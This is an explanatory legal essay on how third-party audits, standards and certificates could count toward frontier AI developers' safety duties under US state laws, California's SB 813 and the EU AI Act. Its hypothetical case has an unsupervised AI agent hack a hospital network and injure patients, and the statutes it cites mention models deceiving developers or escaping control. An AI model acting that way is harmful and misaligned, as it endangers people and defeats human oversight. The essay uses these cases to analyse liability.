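# Meeting AI safety duties through third-party audits against recognised standards

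## Safety duties, standards, audits and certificates

In a third-party safety audit, an organisation that neither belongs to an AI developer nor buys from it examines the developer against criteria stated in advance. Companies have long hired outsiders to check their accounts, and more recently their factories and data security. Legislators now want similar checks on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Illinois became the first American state to require such audits, through an act that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

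An audit may only inform regulators and the public, who draw their own conclusions from the result. A legislature could also give the audit legal effect, by treating a developer that passes against a recognised standard as having met its safety duty. Such a rule would depend heavily on what the auditor examined and on the consequences for anyone who signs a false statement.

### What the laws require of developers

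Three US states have frontier AI laws. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The Illinois act takes effect on the same day, but some of its duties, including the audit, begin a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

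The three laws share most of their wording. They apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and place the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. They cover catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

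Under Californian law, a large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the statute, lists ten topics that the framework must address. They include the capability thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, and the security of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs). The developer decides how to address each topic, but it faces a civil penalty if it breaks its own framework. Developers therefore write much of their own legal duty, and a developer that promises more exposes itself to more possible violations.

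Developers must also publish a transparency report before or when they release each new model, stating its intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models inside the company, which the public could not otherwise observe.

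Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. These include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model or theft of its weights. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report in California, and 72 hours under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

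Finally, no frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not misstate its compliance with its framework. All three states exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation in California. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

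### How this differs from negligence

Apart from these statutes, the general law of negligence applies to AI developers as it does to drivers and doctors. An injured person can recover compensation by showing that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. American judges sometimes express the test for reasonable care as an inequality, following Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). Omitting a precaution is careless when *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the size of the loss. A court decides from the evidence, after the harm has occurred, what a reasonable developer would have done, so developers have no list of required precautions beforehand.

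The frontier AI statutes are much narrower than negligence law, so a developer can meet every statutory deadline and still be careless, for instance by following a weak framework exactly. A developer that misses a reporting deadline breaks the law even if nobody is harmed, whereas a negligence claim needs an injured plaintiff. Statutory penalties are also capped, while compensation in negligence grows with the loss.

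The Californian and New York legislatures acknowledged the gap when they wrote in their findings that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. That statement is in the preamble and is not one of the enforceable duties. All three states also specified that the new duties add to those under other law and relieve nobody of them, so negligence law still applies.

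### How audits entered these laws

The audit requirement first appeared in California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047. The bill would have obliged developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, only requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess risk. New York's RAISE bill, which the State Senate has on file as introduced in 2025, also required an annual audit. Lawmakers removed the clause by amendment, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) recounts, although California's policy working group had recommended third-party audits. Illinois then revived the requirement for large developers, from 1 January 2028.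 In all three audit clauses, the auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and the lead auditor signs to certify the results. SB 1047 and the first RAISE bill placed the audit in a section that also forbade releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so their auditors would have had to judge how much risk is too much. The Illinois audit, by contrast, covers a section on frameworks, reports and truthful statements.

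### Standard, audit, certificate, accreditation

A standard is a published set of requirements, and a recognised standard is one that a law, a regulator or a standards body accepts as a measure of compliance. An auditor needs criteria, because an audit without them produces only an opinion. Where no recognised standard exists, the criteria can be the statute itself or the developer's own framework. A framework works well for this only if its promises are specific. An outsider can check "We test every model for cyberattack skills before release" against records, but not "we take cyber risk seriously". SB 1047 would have required protocols detailed enough for a third party to tell readily whether the developer had followed them. New York law now requires a description "in detail", while California and Illinois law require only a description.

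*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The aim is assurance that information is accurate, that the organisation meets applicable standards, or both. A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what its framework or the statute says. An adequacy assessment checks whether the framework and safeguards would reduce risk enough if the developer followed them perfectly, so a developer can pass a compliance audit and still fail an adequacy assessment.

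A model evaluation, which people often loosely call an audit, is a measurement. For example, evaluators might give a model a hundred hacking tasks and record how many it completes. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, do this kind of testing before some releases, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. The measurement alone does not show whether the developer met a safety duty or standard. An auditor treats it as one piece of evidence and also checks whether the developer ran the test it had promised, ran it on the version it released, and acted on the score.

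Unlike an audit, a consultant's review serves the client, who chooses the questions, receives advice, and may set the report aside. The consultant can also help write the framework, but the same firm is then a poor choice to audit it later, because it would be assessing its own recommendations.

A certificate is the auditor's signed conclusion that a developer meets the criteria, for a stated scope and period. Some standards bodies and certification firms issue a separate document called a certificate. Under the Illinois act, the nearest equivalent is the lead auditor's signature on a longer report, which also describes any material deviations. Accreditation is official or recognised confirmation that the auditor is competent to audit. Government licensing and designation are legal forms of accreditation. The Illinois act requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including access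 to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, but it doesn't set up a body to accredit auditors.

### Who does the assessing, and how sure they are

Standards organisations classify assessments by the assessor's relationship to the thing assessed. In a first-party assessment the developer checks itself, for example by testing a new model and publishing the results in its system card. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest, such as a bank that inspects a model supplier before signing a contract. A third-party assessor is neither the developer nor someone with a user's interest. An assessor can still count as third-party if the audited company pays it, as happens in most industries. The Illinois General Assembly also allows this, provided that neither side holds a financial interest in the other and the fee does not depend on the findings.

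In ordinary auditing, the level of assurance describes how thoroughly the auditor checked, which is separate from whether the auditor was independent. Companies' annual accounts normally receive reasonable assurance. This means the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the chance of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states a positive opinion that the accounts are fairly presented, or that the company complied in all material respects. Under limited assurance, the auditor does less, mainly questioning staff and looking for figures that do not fit, and concludes only that nothing came to their attention to suggest a material problem. Reasonable assurance provides a high level of confidence but not a guarantee, because the auditor can still miss a carefully hidden fraud.

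A limited assurance engagement at an AI developer might consist of reading the framework, interviewing the head of safety and comparing published summaries with internal ones. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would want the raw test logs, a sample of tests to run again, and records showing who approved each release. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible, the highest of which would let an auditor rule out materially significant deception by the developer. The Illinois act does not specify a level of assurance. It calls for audits consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but auditors have not yet agreed what those are for frontier AI.

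### A certificate in March, a disaster in September

A hypothetical example illustrates these distinctions. Dunmore is a large frontier developer subject to the Illinois act, some year after 2028. It has published a framework and hired an independent auditor with good access to its records. In March the auditor signs a certificate giving reasonable assurance that Dunmore substantially complied with its framework and the audited section of the act during the previous calendar year. In June Dunmore retrains its main model to work for longer without supervision. In September an unsupervised agent running on that model breaks into a hospital group's network and disables it. More than fifty patients die or are seriously injured.

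| Fact | Does the March certificate cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dunmore published a framework on all the required topics | Yes | The auditor compared the document with the act |
| Dunmore ran the tests and applied the safeguards it had promised last year | Yes | The auditor checked a sample of the records, so an isolated lapse could escape notice |
| Dunmore described its compliance truthfully last year | Yes, subject to the same limits | The ban on false statements is in the audited section |
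| Dunmore reported earlier incidents within 72 hours | No | That deadline is in another section of the act, though the auditor does check the framework's own incident procedures |
| The danger thresholds and safeguards were strict enough | No | This is a matter for an adequacy assessment |
| The model was safe after the June retraining | No | The change came after the audit period |
| Dunmore took reasonable care to protect people such as the patients | No | A court decides this under negligence law |

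The June retraining is ordinary, since developers change their models and the software around them all the time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that audit findings state explicit conditions and lapse when those conditions no longer hold. Without such conditions, a yearly certificate would stay on Dunmore's website through the summer, and the next audit would not examine the June change until the following March.

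The disaster could happen even if the certificate was correct. Dunmore may have kept every promise in a framework that set its threshold for dangerous autonomy too high. Or it may have hidden a failed test from the auditor, in which case the March conclusion was already false when it was signed. The injured patients and their families would sue in either case, and Dunmore's lawyers would offer the certificate in its defence.

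## What legal weight a passed audit can carry

Dunmore's lawyers can offer the March certificate in court, but how much it helps them depends on the legal effect a legislature has given it. In law, a party has discharged a duty once it owes nothing more under that duty. An audit discharges a safety duty if passing it settles that the developer complied, so that a court or regulator may not re-examine the developer's conduct.

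Legislatures can also choose something weaker. In rough order of strength, a passed audit can have:

1. no legal effect;
2. the status of relevant evidence, which a court weighs with everything else;
3. a rebuttable presumption, under which the court treats the duty as met until someone proves otherwise;
4. an affirmative defence, which defeats the claim if the developer proves certain facts;
5. deemed compliance, under which meeting one set of rules counts as meeting another;
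6. immunity, which blocks the claim altogether.

The order is only rough because a narrow immunity can protect a developer less than a broad defence. Protection also depends on who is suing, so a rule that protects Dunmore against a state attorney general seeking a penalty may not protect it against the patients' families. An attorney general and injured people suing in negligence both normally carry the burden of proof, which means they must persuade the court that their account is more likely true than not.

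### How courts treat compliance when the legislature is silent

Illinois requires developers to be audited but gives them no legal protection for passing. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says the act creates no private right of action, so nobody can claim damages for a breach of it. The families would have to sue Dunmore under the ordinary law of negligence.

Under those rules, compliance with an industry's custom is evidence of care but does not prove it. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off the New Jersey coast in March 1928. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their masters missed storm warnings that would have led them to take shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios then, but Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable. He reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt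 an available precaution, and that the courts ultimately decide what care requires.

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* is the American Law Institute's summary of US tort law, and many courts follow it. Under section 13, following the custom of others in similar circumstances is evidence of care but "does not preclude a finding of negligence". Under section 16, a defendant that obeyed a relevant statute can likewise be negligent for omitting further precautions, unless the statute forbids them.

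There are good reasons for this caution. If custom were conclusive, the companies in an industry could lower their legal duty by all neglecting the same precaution. Legislatures write statutes in advance for typical cases and revise them slowly. A standard reflects an earlier estimate of the probability and size of a loss. When a new model raises either one, a precaution that the standard left out may become worth taking under Hand's inequality.

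Under section 14 of the *Restatement*, a defendant that breaks a safety statute without excuse is negligent for that reason alone, if the legislature meant the statute to protect people like the victim from that type of accident. Compliance with the statute, however, is only evidence that the defendant was not negligent.

Evidence of compliance can still decide a case. In *Ramirez v. Plough, Inc.* (1993), a child developed Reye's syndrome after his mother gave him aspirin whose English warning she could not read. The Supreme Court of California accepted that complying with a statute does not usually rule out negligence, but it found for the manufacturer because legislators had considered foreign-language labelling in detail and required warnings only in English. Compliance therefore carries most weight where lawmakers have addressed the precaution in dispute.

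A safety certificate is less direct evidence of reasonable care than compliance itself. Dunmore's jury would have to infer from the certificate that Dunmore followed its framework, and then infer from its compliance that it took reasonable care. The families could challenge the first inference by showing that the auditor sampled too few records, or the second by showing that the framework was weak.

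### California's evidence clause

California has written part of this doctrine into a statute on audits, SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. Section 8898.4(b) applies to lawsuits alleging that the development, modification or use of an AI system or model caused harm. In these lawsuits, "the fact that an audit has been performed in accordance with a standard identified" under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

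The clause does not shift the burden of proof. The families would still have to prove carelessness, Dunmore could cite its audit, and the jury would decide how much weight to give it. A Mondaq legal briefing (2026) calls the exact meaning of the phrase unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause seems to give developers little practical benefit, because Californian courts already admit relevant evidence unless another rule excludes it, and the clause does not override those rules. For example, the hearsay rule may keep out a written report unless its author testifies or an exception applies.

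The wording also helps plaintiffs as much as defendants, because it covers the fact that an audit took place, whether or not the developer passed. The families could use a report full of criticisms to show that Dunmore knew about a weakness and released the model anyway. Developers get one safeguard in section 8898.4(a): failing to meet a standard under the act does not create liability on its own. The same subsection leaves audits voluntary.

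It is also unclear which standards count as "identified". The state's Government Operations Agency must consider existing standards when it writes its criteria for designating auditors and must convene working groups on identifying standards, but it has no express duty to publish a list of standards that count in court. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that giving undefined standards weight in litigation would create uncertainty and could lead to voluntary audits being expected. The agency had until January 2028 to publish its criteria, but Mondaq reports that Newsom has moved the deadline to 1 May 2027 by executive order.

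### From a complete defence to a piece of evidence

SB 813 originally offered developers much more protection. The bill's versions and committee analyses, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), show that protection shrinking over 17 months.

On 26 March 2025 Senator Jerry McNerney amended an unrelated bill to have the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. Certification at the time of the plaintiff's injuries would have been an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. A developer would have had to prove only that it held the certification, and the plaintiff could not have overcome the defence by proving carelessness. Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee described the effect as "civil immunity" and noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom,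 hoped to become one of the certifying bodies.

The committee approved the bill 10–0, subject to amendments. The 1 May 2025 version replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had exercised reasonable care. A plaintiff could overcome this presumption with admissible evidence that "the court finds contrary to the presumption".

Staff of the Senate Appropriations Committee still called this presumption a shield against liability, but it would have given developers little protection. A plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove a lack of reasonable care, so a presumption of care adds little to that burden. It would have mattered most to plaintiffs who have no direct evidence of what the developer did and ask a jury to infer carelessness from the accident itself. Legislators can strengthen a presumption by requiring unusually strong evidence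 to overcome it or by limiting which facts can overcome it, but the May text did neither.

The Appropriations Committee held the bill later that month. When McNerney revived it on 5 January 2026, he removed the presumption and kept the certifying bodies, now called independent verification organisations. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the new version "lacks clear incentives", according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which represent opposite sides in injury lawsuits, both remained listed as opponents.

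McNerney rewrote the bill again in June but still gave audits no effect in lawsuits. Amendments in the Assembly's privacy committee added the evidence clause on 1 July, among changes that committee staff attributed to stakeholder feedback. The clause initially covered an audit "performed on the system or model" under a standard "published" by the state. On 24 August legislators deleted "on the system or model" and changed "published" to "identified". Two days later they redefined a covered AI audit as an examination of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. The previous definition concerned whether the model itself met minimum safety requirements.

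The final votes were 67 to 6 in the Assembly and 37 to 0 in the Senate, according to CalMatters. Under the enacted version, an audit can be relevant to a case about harm caused by a model, even if nobody tested that model.

### The European presumption of conformity

A presumption of compliance helps a developer more when the developer would otherwise have to prove compliance. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places that burden on providers (companies that put AI systems or models on the market). Article 40 makes this easier for providers that follow a harmonised standard, meaning one that European standards bodies draft at the European Commission's request and the Commission then lists in the EU's *Official Journal*. Systems and models that conform to such a standard "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the act's requirements, but only to the extent that the standard covers those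 requirements.

A regulator who disagrees has to show that the product does not meet the standard, or that the standard is inadequate. Under Article 82, national authorities can also order changes to a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, if it complies with the act but still endangers people.

For general-purpose models, the act lets codes of practice stand in temporarily for harmonised standards. Article 53 sets documentation and copyright duties for these models in general. Article 55 adds duties such as model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity for the most capable ones, which the act calls models with systemic risk. Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), providers "may rely on codes of practice" to show the Commission that they comply until a harmonised standard appears. Following a code does not bring the presumption of conformity that a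 harmonised standard does. A provider that uses neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance".

These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has endorsed a code of practice. The European standards bodies have concentrated on high-risk systems, so frontier developers have so far been able to rely on the code but not on the presumption of conformity.

Following a standard and hiring an auditor are separate matters in this scheme. Article 43 sets out when a provider of a high-risk system needs a notified body, which is an assessment organisation that a member state has approved for the purpose:

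- Providers of biometric systems may assess themselves if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own common specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body.
- Providers of the other systems on the act's list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, assess themselves. They check their own quality management and technical documents, then sign a declaration of conformity.
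- Makers of products that already need approval under EU safety law, such as many medical devices, follow the procedure in that law, which often involves a notified body.
- Providers of general-purpose models need no notified body. They answer to the Commission's AI Office, which can request information and evaluate a model itself.

A company can thus benefit from the presumption without an outside audit, because the presumption depends on actually meeting the standard. Article 42(2) makes a partial exception for high-risk systems certified under a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme, which are presumed to meet the act's cybersecurity requirements as far as the certificate covers them.

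A passed audit does not settle a claim for compensation. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026, courts presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it did not meet mandatory safety requirements. The directive contains no matching presumption in favour of a product that met them.

### Defences in Ohio, Texas and Colorado

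An affirmative defence lets a defendant win even if the plaintiff proves every part of the claim, provided the defendant proves the facts that the statute lists. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018, which remains in force, gives businesses this defence to "any cause of action sounding in tort" that alleges a failure to maintain reasonable security controls caused a data breach. The business has to prove that it created, maintained and followed a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. Recognised frameworks include the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, and the ISO 27000 family of international standards. When a framework is revised, businesses have a year to conform to the new version.

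Ohio's law does not require an audit. A business that has one would use the report to help prove that its programme conformed, and the plaintiff could dispute the report. Much of the trial might therefore concern the same security failures as an ordinary negligence case. But the framework narrows the argument to a known list of controls, rather than everything a careful business might have done.

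Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act includes a defence written specifically for AI. The Act has applied since 1 January 2026 and bans a short list of mostly intentional abuses, such as developing a system to encourage self-harm. Only the attorney general can enforce it. Under section 552.105(e) of the Texas Business and Commerce Code, a defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation in certain ways, including feedback from others, adversarial testing, and an internal review by a defendant that "substantially complies with" NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or a similar recognised framework.

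This defence is narrower than its common name, the NIST safe harbour, suggests. Read literally, it protects a defendant that finds its own violation while following the framework. A company that followed the framework faithfully but first heard of the problem from the attorney general would not qualify on that ground. The defence also would not help Dunmore against the families, because it applies only to actions the attorney general brings under the act.

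Colorado's 2024 AI act went further. It presumed that developers had used reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems if they met its detailed requirements. It also gave them a defence if they found and corrected a violation and otherwise complied with NIST's AI framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Both protections applied only in lawsuits brought by the attorney general. Legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions. The 2024 presumption and defence never took effect and are now useful mainly as drafting examples.

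Ohio, Texas and Colorado did not make holding a certificate the fact that a defendant had to prove, but McNerney's draft of March 2025 did. The difference is large in practice, because a defendant that must prove conformity bears the risk that its auditor was wrong, whereas the people it injured bear that risk if it need only produce a certificate.

### Deemed compliance in Illinois

Deeming clauses mostly exist to spare companies from following two overlapping sets of rules. The Illinois act has one for federal law. The state's emergency management agency, after consulting the attorney general, must designate any federal laws, regulations or guidance documents whose requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. These federal requirements must cover incident reporting, the reduction of catastrophic risk, and independent third-party audits. Morrison Foerster notes that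 the California and New York deeming clauses do not include the audit requirement.

A developer must declare that it intends to use this route. It then counts as compliant with the corresponding Illinois duties to the extent that it "meets the standards of, or complies with the requirements imposed or stated by" the federal regime. Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI law that would qualify.

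This clause mentions audits only as one feature that the federal regime must have. The developer is protected only if it actually meets the federal requirements. A certificate is some evidence that it does, but would not protect a developer that had in fact fallen short. In a penalty case, the attorney general would presumably have to show a breach of the federal rules instead of the state ones. The clause also covers only duties under the act and does not affect negligence claims.

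### Immunity

A defendant with immunity has to show only that it belongs to the protected class and that the immunity covers the claim. It can then ask the judge to dismiss the case before the plaintiff obtains internal documents or questions witnesses. No US frontier AI law grants immunity to developers that pass an audit.

One example already in force is a federal public health law, the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005. Under the Act, makers of vaccines and other countermeasures covered by an emergency declaration are "immune from suit and liability" for losses arising from their use. The exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual.

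The SAFETY Act of 2002, also in force, comes closer to rewarding a company for passing a review. If the Secretary of Homeland Security has approved a company's anti-terrorism technology and the company is sued after a terrorist attack, courts presume that it has a strong defence normally reserved for government contractors. A plaintiff can overcome this presumption only by showing fraud or wilful misconduct in the information that the company gave the Secretary. The presumption works almost like immunity, because evidence of careless design cannot overcome it. However, the reviewer is a government department, not an auditor that the company chose and paid.

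### Who wins the Dunmore case

Suppose a jury looking only at Dunmore's conduct would find that a careful developer would have retested the model after the June retraining, and that retesting would have prevented the attack. The families would then win if there were no certificate, and the table shows whether each rule changes that result. The two middle rules use the wording of California's 2025 drafts, and the fifth assumes that Illinois has designated a federal regime.

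| Effect of the certificate | If the certificate is correct | If Dunmore hid a failed test |
|---|---|---|
| None | The families win | The families win, and the concealment strengthens their case |
| Relevant evidence | The families win, because last year's compliance says little about the June change | The families win |
| Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | The families win once they introduce their evidence about June | The families win |
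| Affirmative defence | Dunmore wins if the certification was still valid in September and covered the retrained model | Dunmore may still win, unless the claim is one of intentional misconduct |
| Deemed compliance | The families win. Dunmore defeats a penalty claim under the corresponding Illinois duties if it met the federal rules | The families win. The attorney general can also win if the concealment broke the federal rules |
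| Immunity | Dunmore wins before trial | Dunmore wins unless the statute has an exception that fits, such as one for fraud |

The outcome for the families changes between the presumption and the affirmative defence. Up to and including the presumption, a jury still decides whether Dunmore was careful and considers the certificate as part of the evidence. Under the defence, the question is whether Dunmore held a valid certification, so the certification's terms become critical. McNerney's 2025 drafts required each certifying organisation to specify the scope and duration of its certifications and how large an update would require a new one. If the June retraining exceeded that limit, Dunmore would have lost its defence in June.

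These results assume that the families have good evidence. In a closer case, a certificate that counts only as evidence could persuade a doubtful jury that Dunmore was a careful company. The presumption could also defeat families who never obtained the June records. The European rule would not decide their claim, but it would help Dunmore answer a regulator if a harmonised standard covered the retraining. If an Ohio-style defence were extended to AI, the parties would dispute whether Dunmore's safety programme still conformed to its framework in September.

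### The argument for discharge

When a certificate is only evidence, the families can challenge every step between the auditor's signature and the conclusion that Dunmore took care. A legislature that lets the certificate discharge the duty accepts those steps in advance, for every developer and accident the rule covers. Its argument is that a competent examination before the harm can replace a court's examination afterwards, and can tell developers earlier what they need to do. That argument rests on five premises.

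1. **An adequate standard exists.** A developer that meets the standard has taken the care that the duty demands. If Dunmore could meet it with a danger threshold set too high, a correct certificate would discharge a duty that Dunmore had not performed.
2. **An auditor can tell whether the developer meets it.** The auditor needs enough access, skill and time, and tests that measure what the standard requires. Otherwise Dunmore could pass because nobody was able to see the fault.
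3. **Auditors report what they find.** An auditor that discovers a serious failing must be willing to refuse the certificate, even if the developer pays its fee and can hire someone else next year.
4. **Developers keep taking care once certified.** The certificate describes a past period, while the protection applies when the harm occurs. Dunmore must have reason to test the model again in June, although its certificate is already signed.
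5. **False statements are caught and punished.** Auditors depend partly on what developers tell them, and the public depends on what auditors sign. If Dunmore can hide a failed test at little risk, the certificate may be worthless on the very point that later causes the harm.

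## What frontier AI laws and bills now ask of auditors

Whether those five premises hold depends partly on the job that lawmakers give the auditor, which varies across American laws and bills. Illinois has enacted a compulsory annual audit. California has enacted two laws that regulate auditors but do not require developers to hire one. The first is SB 813, which contains the evidence clause, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises the second. In New York, Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced an audit bill, S10373 (New York State Senate, 2026), on 15 May. Representative Jay Obernolte has proposed the most demanding scheme in the *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), whose text is dated 22 July. His bill contains both a compliance audit and a separate adequacy assessment.

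| | Illinois (enacted) | California (enacted) | New York S10373 (bill) | FRONTIER Act compliance audit (bill) | FRONTIER Act adequacy assessment (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must undergo it | Large frontier developers | Nobody | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers, by a different definition | Very large frontier developers |
| Against what | The act's section on frameworks, reports and truthful statements | State law, by way of the controls needed to comply with it | The developer's framework | The developer's framework | Whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk |
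| How often | Yearly from 2028 | When a developer chooses | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| By whom | A competent auditor the developer picks | A registered auditor from 2029, who may also be a designated IVO | An accredited verifier from 2029 | A competent auditor the developer picks | A federally licensed IVO |
| With what access | Materials reasonably necessary | Whatever the developer agrees to | Materials reasonably necessary, at a level the state sets | Materials, records, staff and systems | Materials, records, staff and systems |
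| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | Details of registered auditors | The verifier's summary | A summary and a redacted report | A summary and a redacted report |

### Illinois

The Illinois act passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Levi and colleagues note that Governor Pritzker signed it despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers.

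The auditor checks compliance with all of section 10, which contains most of a large developer's duties to the state. These include duties on frameworks and their annual review, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, truthful statements and limits on redaction. Three sets of duties are outside section 10: incident deadlines, whistleblower protections, and an annual disclosure statement in which the developer identifies itself and its main owners. If Dunmore punished an engineer for reporting a danger, the auditor would have no clear duty to mention it.

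The first audits may reveal little about frameworks. The duty to hire an auditor begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The Illinois duty to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who started work that month would find almost no record of compliance with it. Auditors would have more to examine on transparency reports and the ban on false statements, which apply a year earlier. The act does not specify what period each audit must cover or when it must be finished. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the audit duty begins.

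Under the act, the auditor receives all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions are hard to reconcile with the requirement to follow generally accepted auditing standards, under which auditors are normally expected to keep a written record of the evidence for their conclusions.

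The Illinois General Assembly prescribed the contents of the audit report in some detail. The auditor must describe:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with section 10;
- any material deviation, with an explanation of why it happened and recommendations for improving compliance;
- the developer's internal controls, including whether it has named senior staff to run them and given those staff enough power;
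- the methods used, the kind of information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get the redacted copy. If they ask for access to the report itself, the act again lets the developer redact it. But another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the agency or the attorney general from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some. It is therefore unclear whether the attorney general can read a full report without first going to court.

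The audit is required in addition to a developer's other duties. Even with a clean report, a developer must still publish, report incidents and follow its framework, and the attorney general can sue over a breach that the auditor missed. A developer that hires no auditor breaks the law even if its safety record is perfect, and it faces the same maximum penalties as one that ignores its own framework. The act sets no separate penalty for a critical report, but such a report would give the attorney general a list of possible violations to investigate.

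### California

AB 1405 covers auditors of all kinds of AI, not just frontier models. From 1 January 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a covered AI audit in California must first register with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit examines a company's internal controls for complying with state law. The public will be able to report an auditor's misconduct through the registry. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

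To register, an auditor must list the Californian laws it audits against, its certifications and its services, according to Mondaq. It must also submit an operating procedure that refers to published standards, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and NIST. These requirements give customers information about an auditor but do not test its competence. Certified accountants in good standing are exempt from some reporting and independence rules because the state's accountancy board already regulates them.

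The act also requires auditors to include in each report at least the scope of the audit, its results with supporting documents, its limitations, the steps needed to fix any deficiency, and whether the company followed its own internal safety standards. The auditor must give the company the report with a signed statement that the audit followed the act, and must keep its records for at least ten years.

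SB 813 adds a second, optional tier of independent verification organisations (IVOs). Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes the framework as voluntary and flexible and says it takes effect on 1 January. An applicant for designation must demonstrate its qualifications and name the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use. The agency must write procedures for suspending or terminating designations, taking account of misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity. Once designated, an IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its own methods, governance and funding, but it need not report on the companies it has examined.

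The expertise that earns an IVO its designation does not match the audit that the law defines. The agency designates IVOs for their ability to assess an AI system's risks, which an adequacy assessment requires, whereas a covered audit concerns internal controls for legal compliance. An IVO may sell both services, but no California law requires developers to buy either, and the act does not require IVOs to conduct compliance audits.

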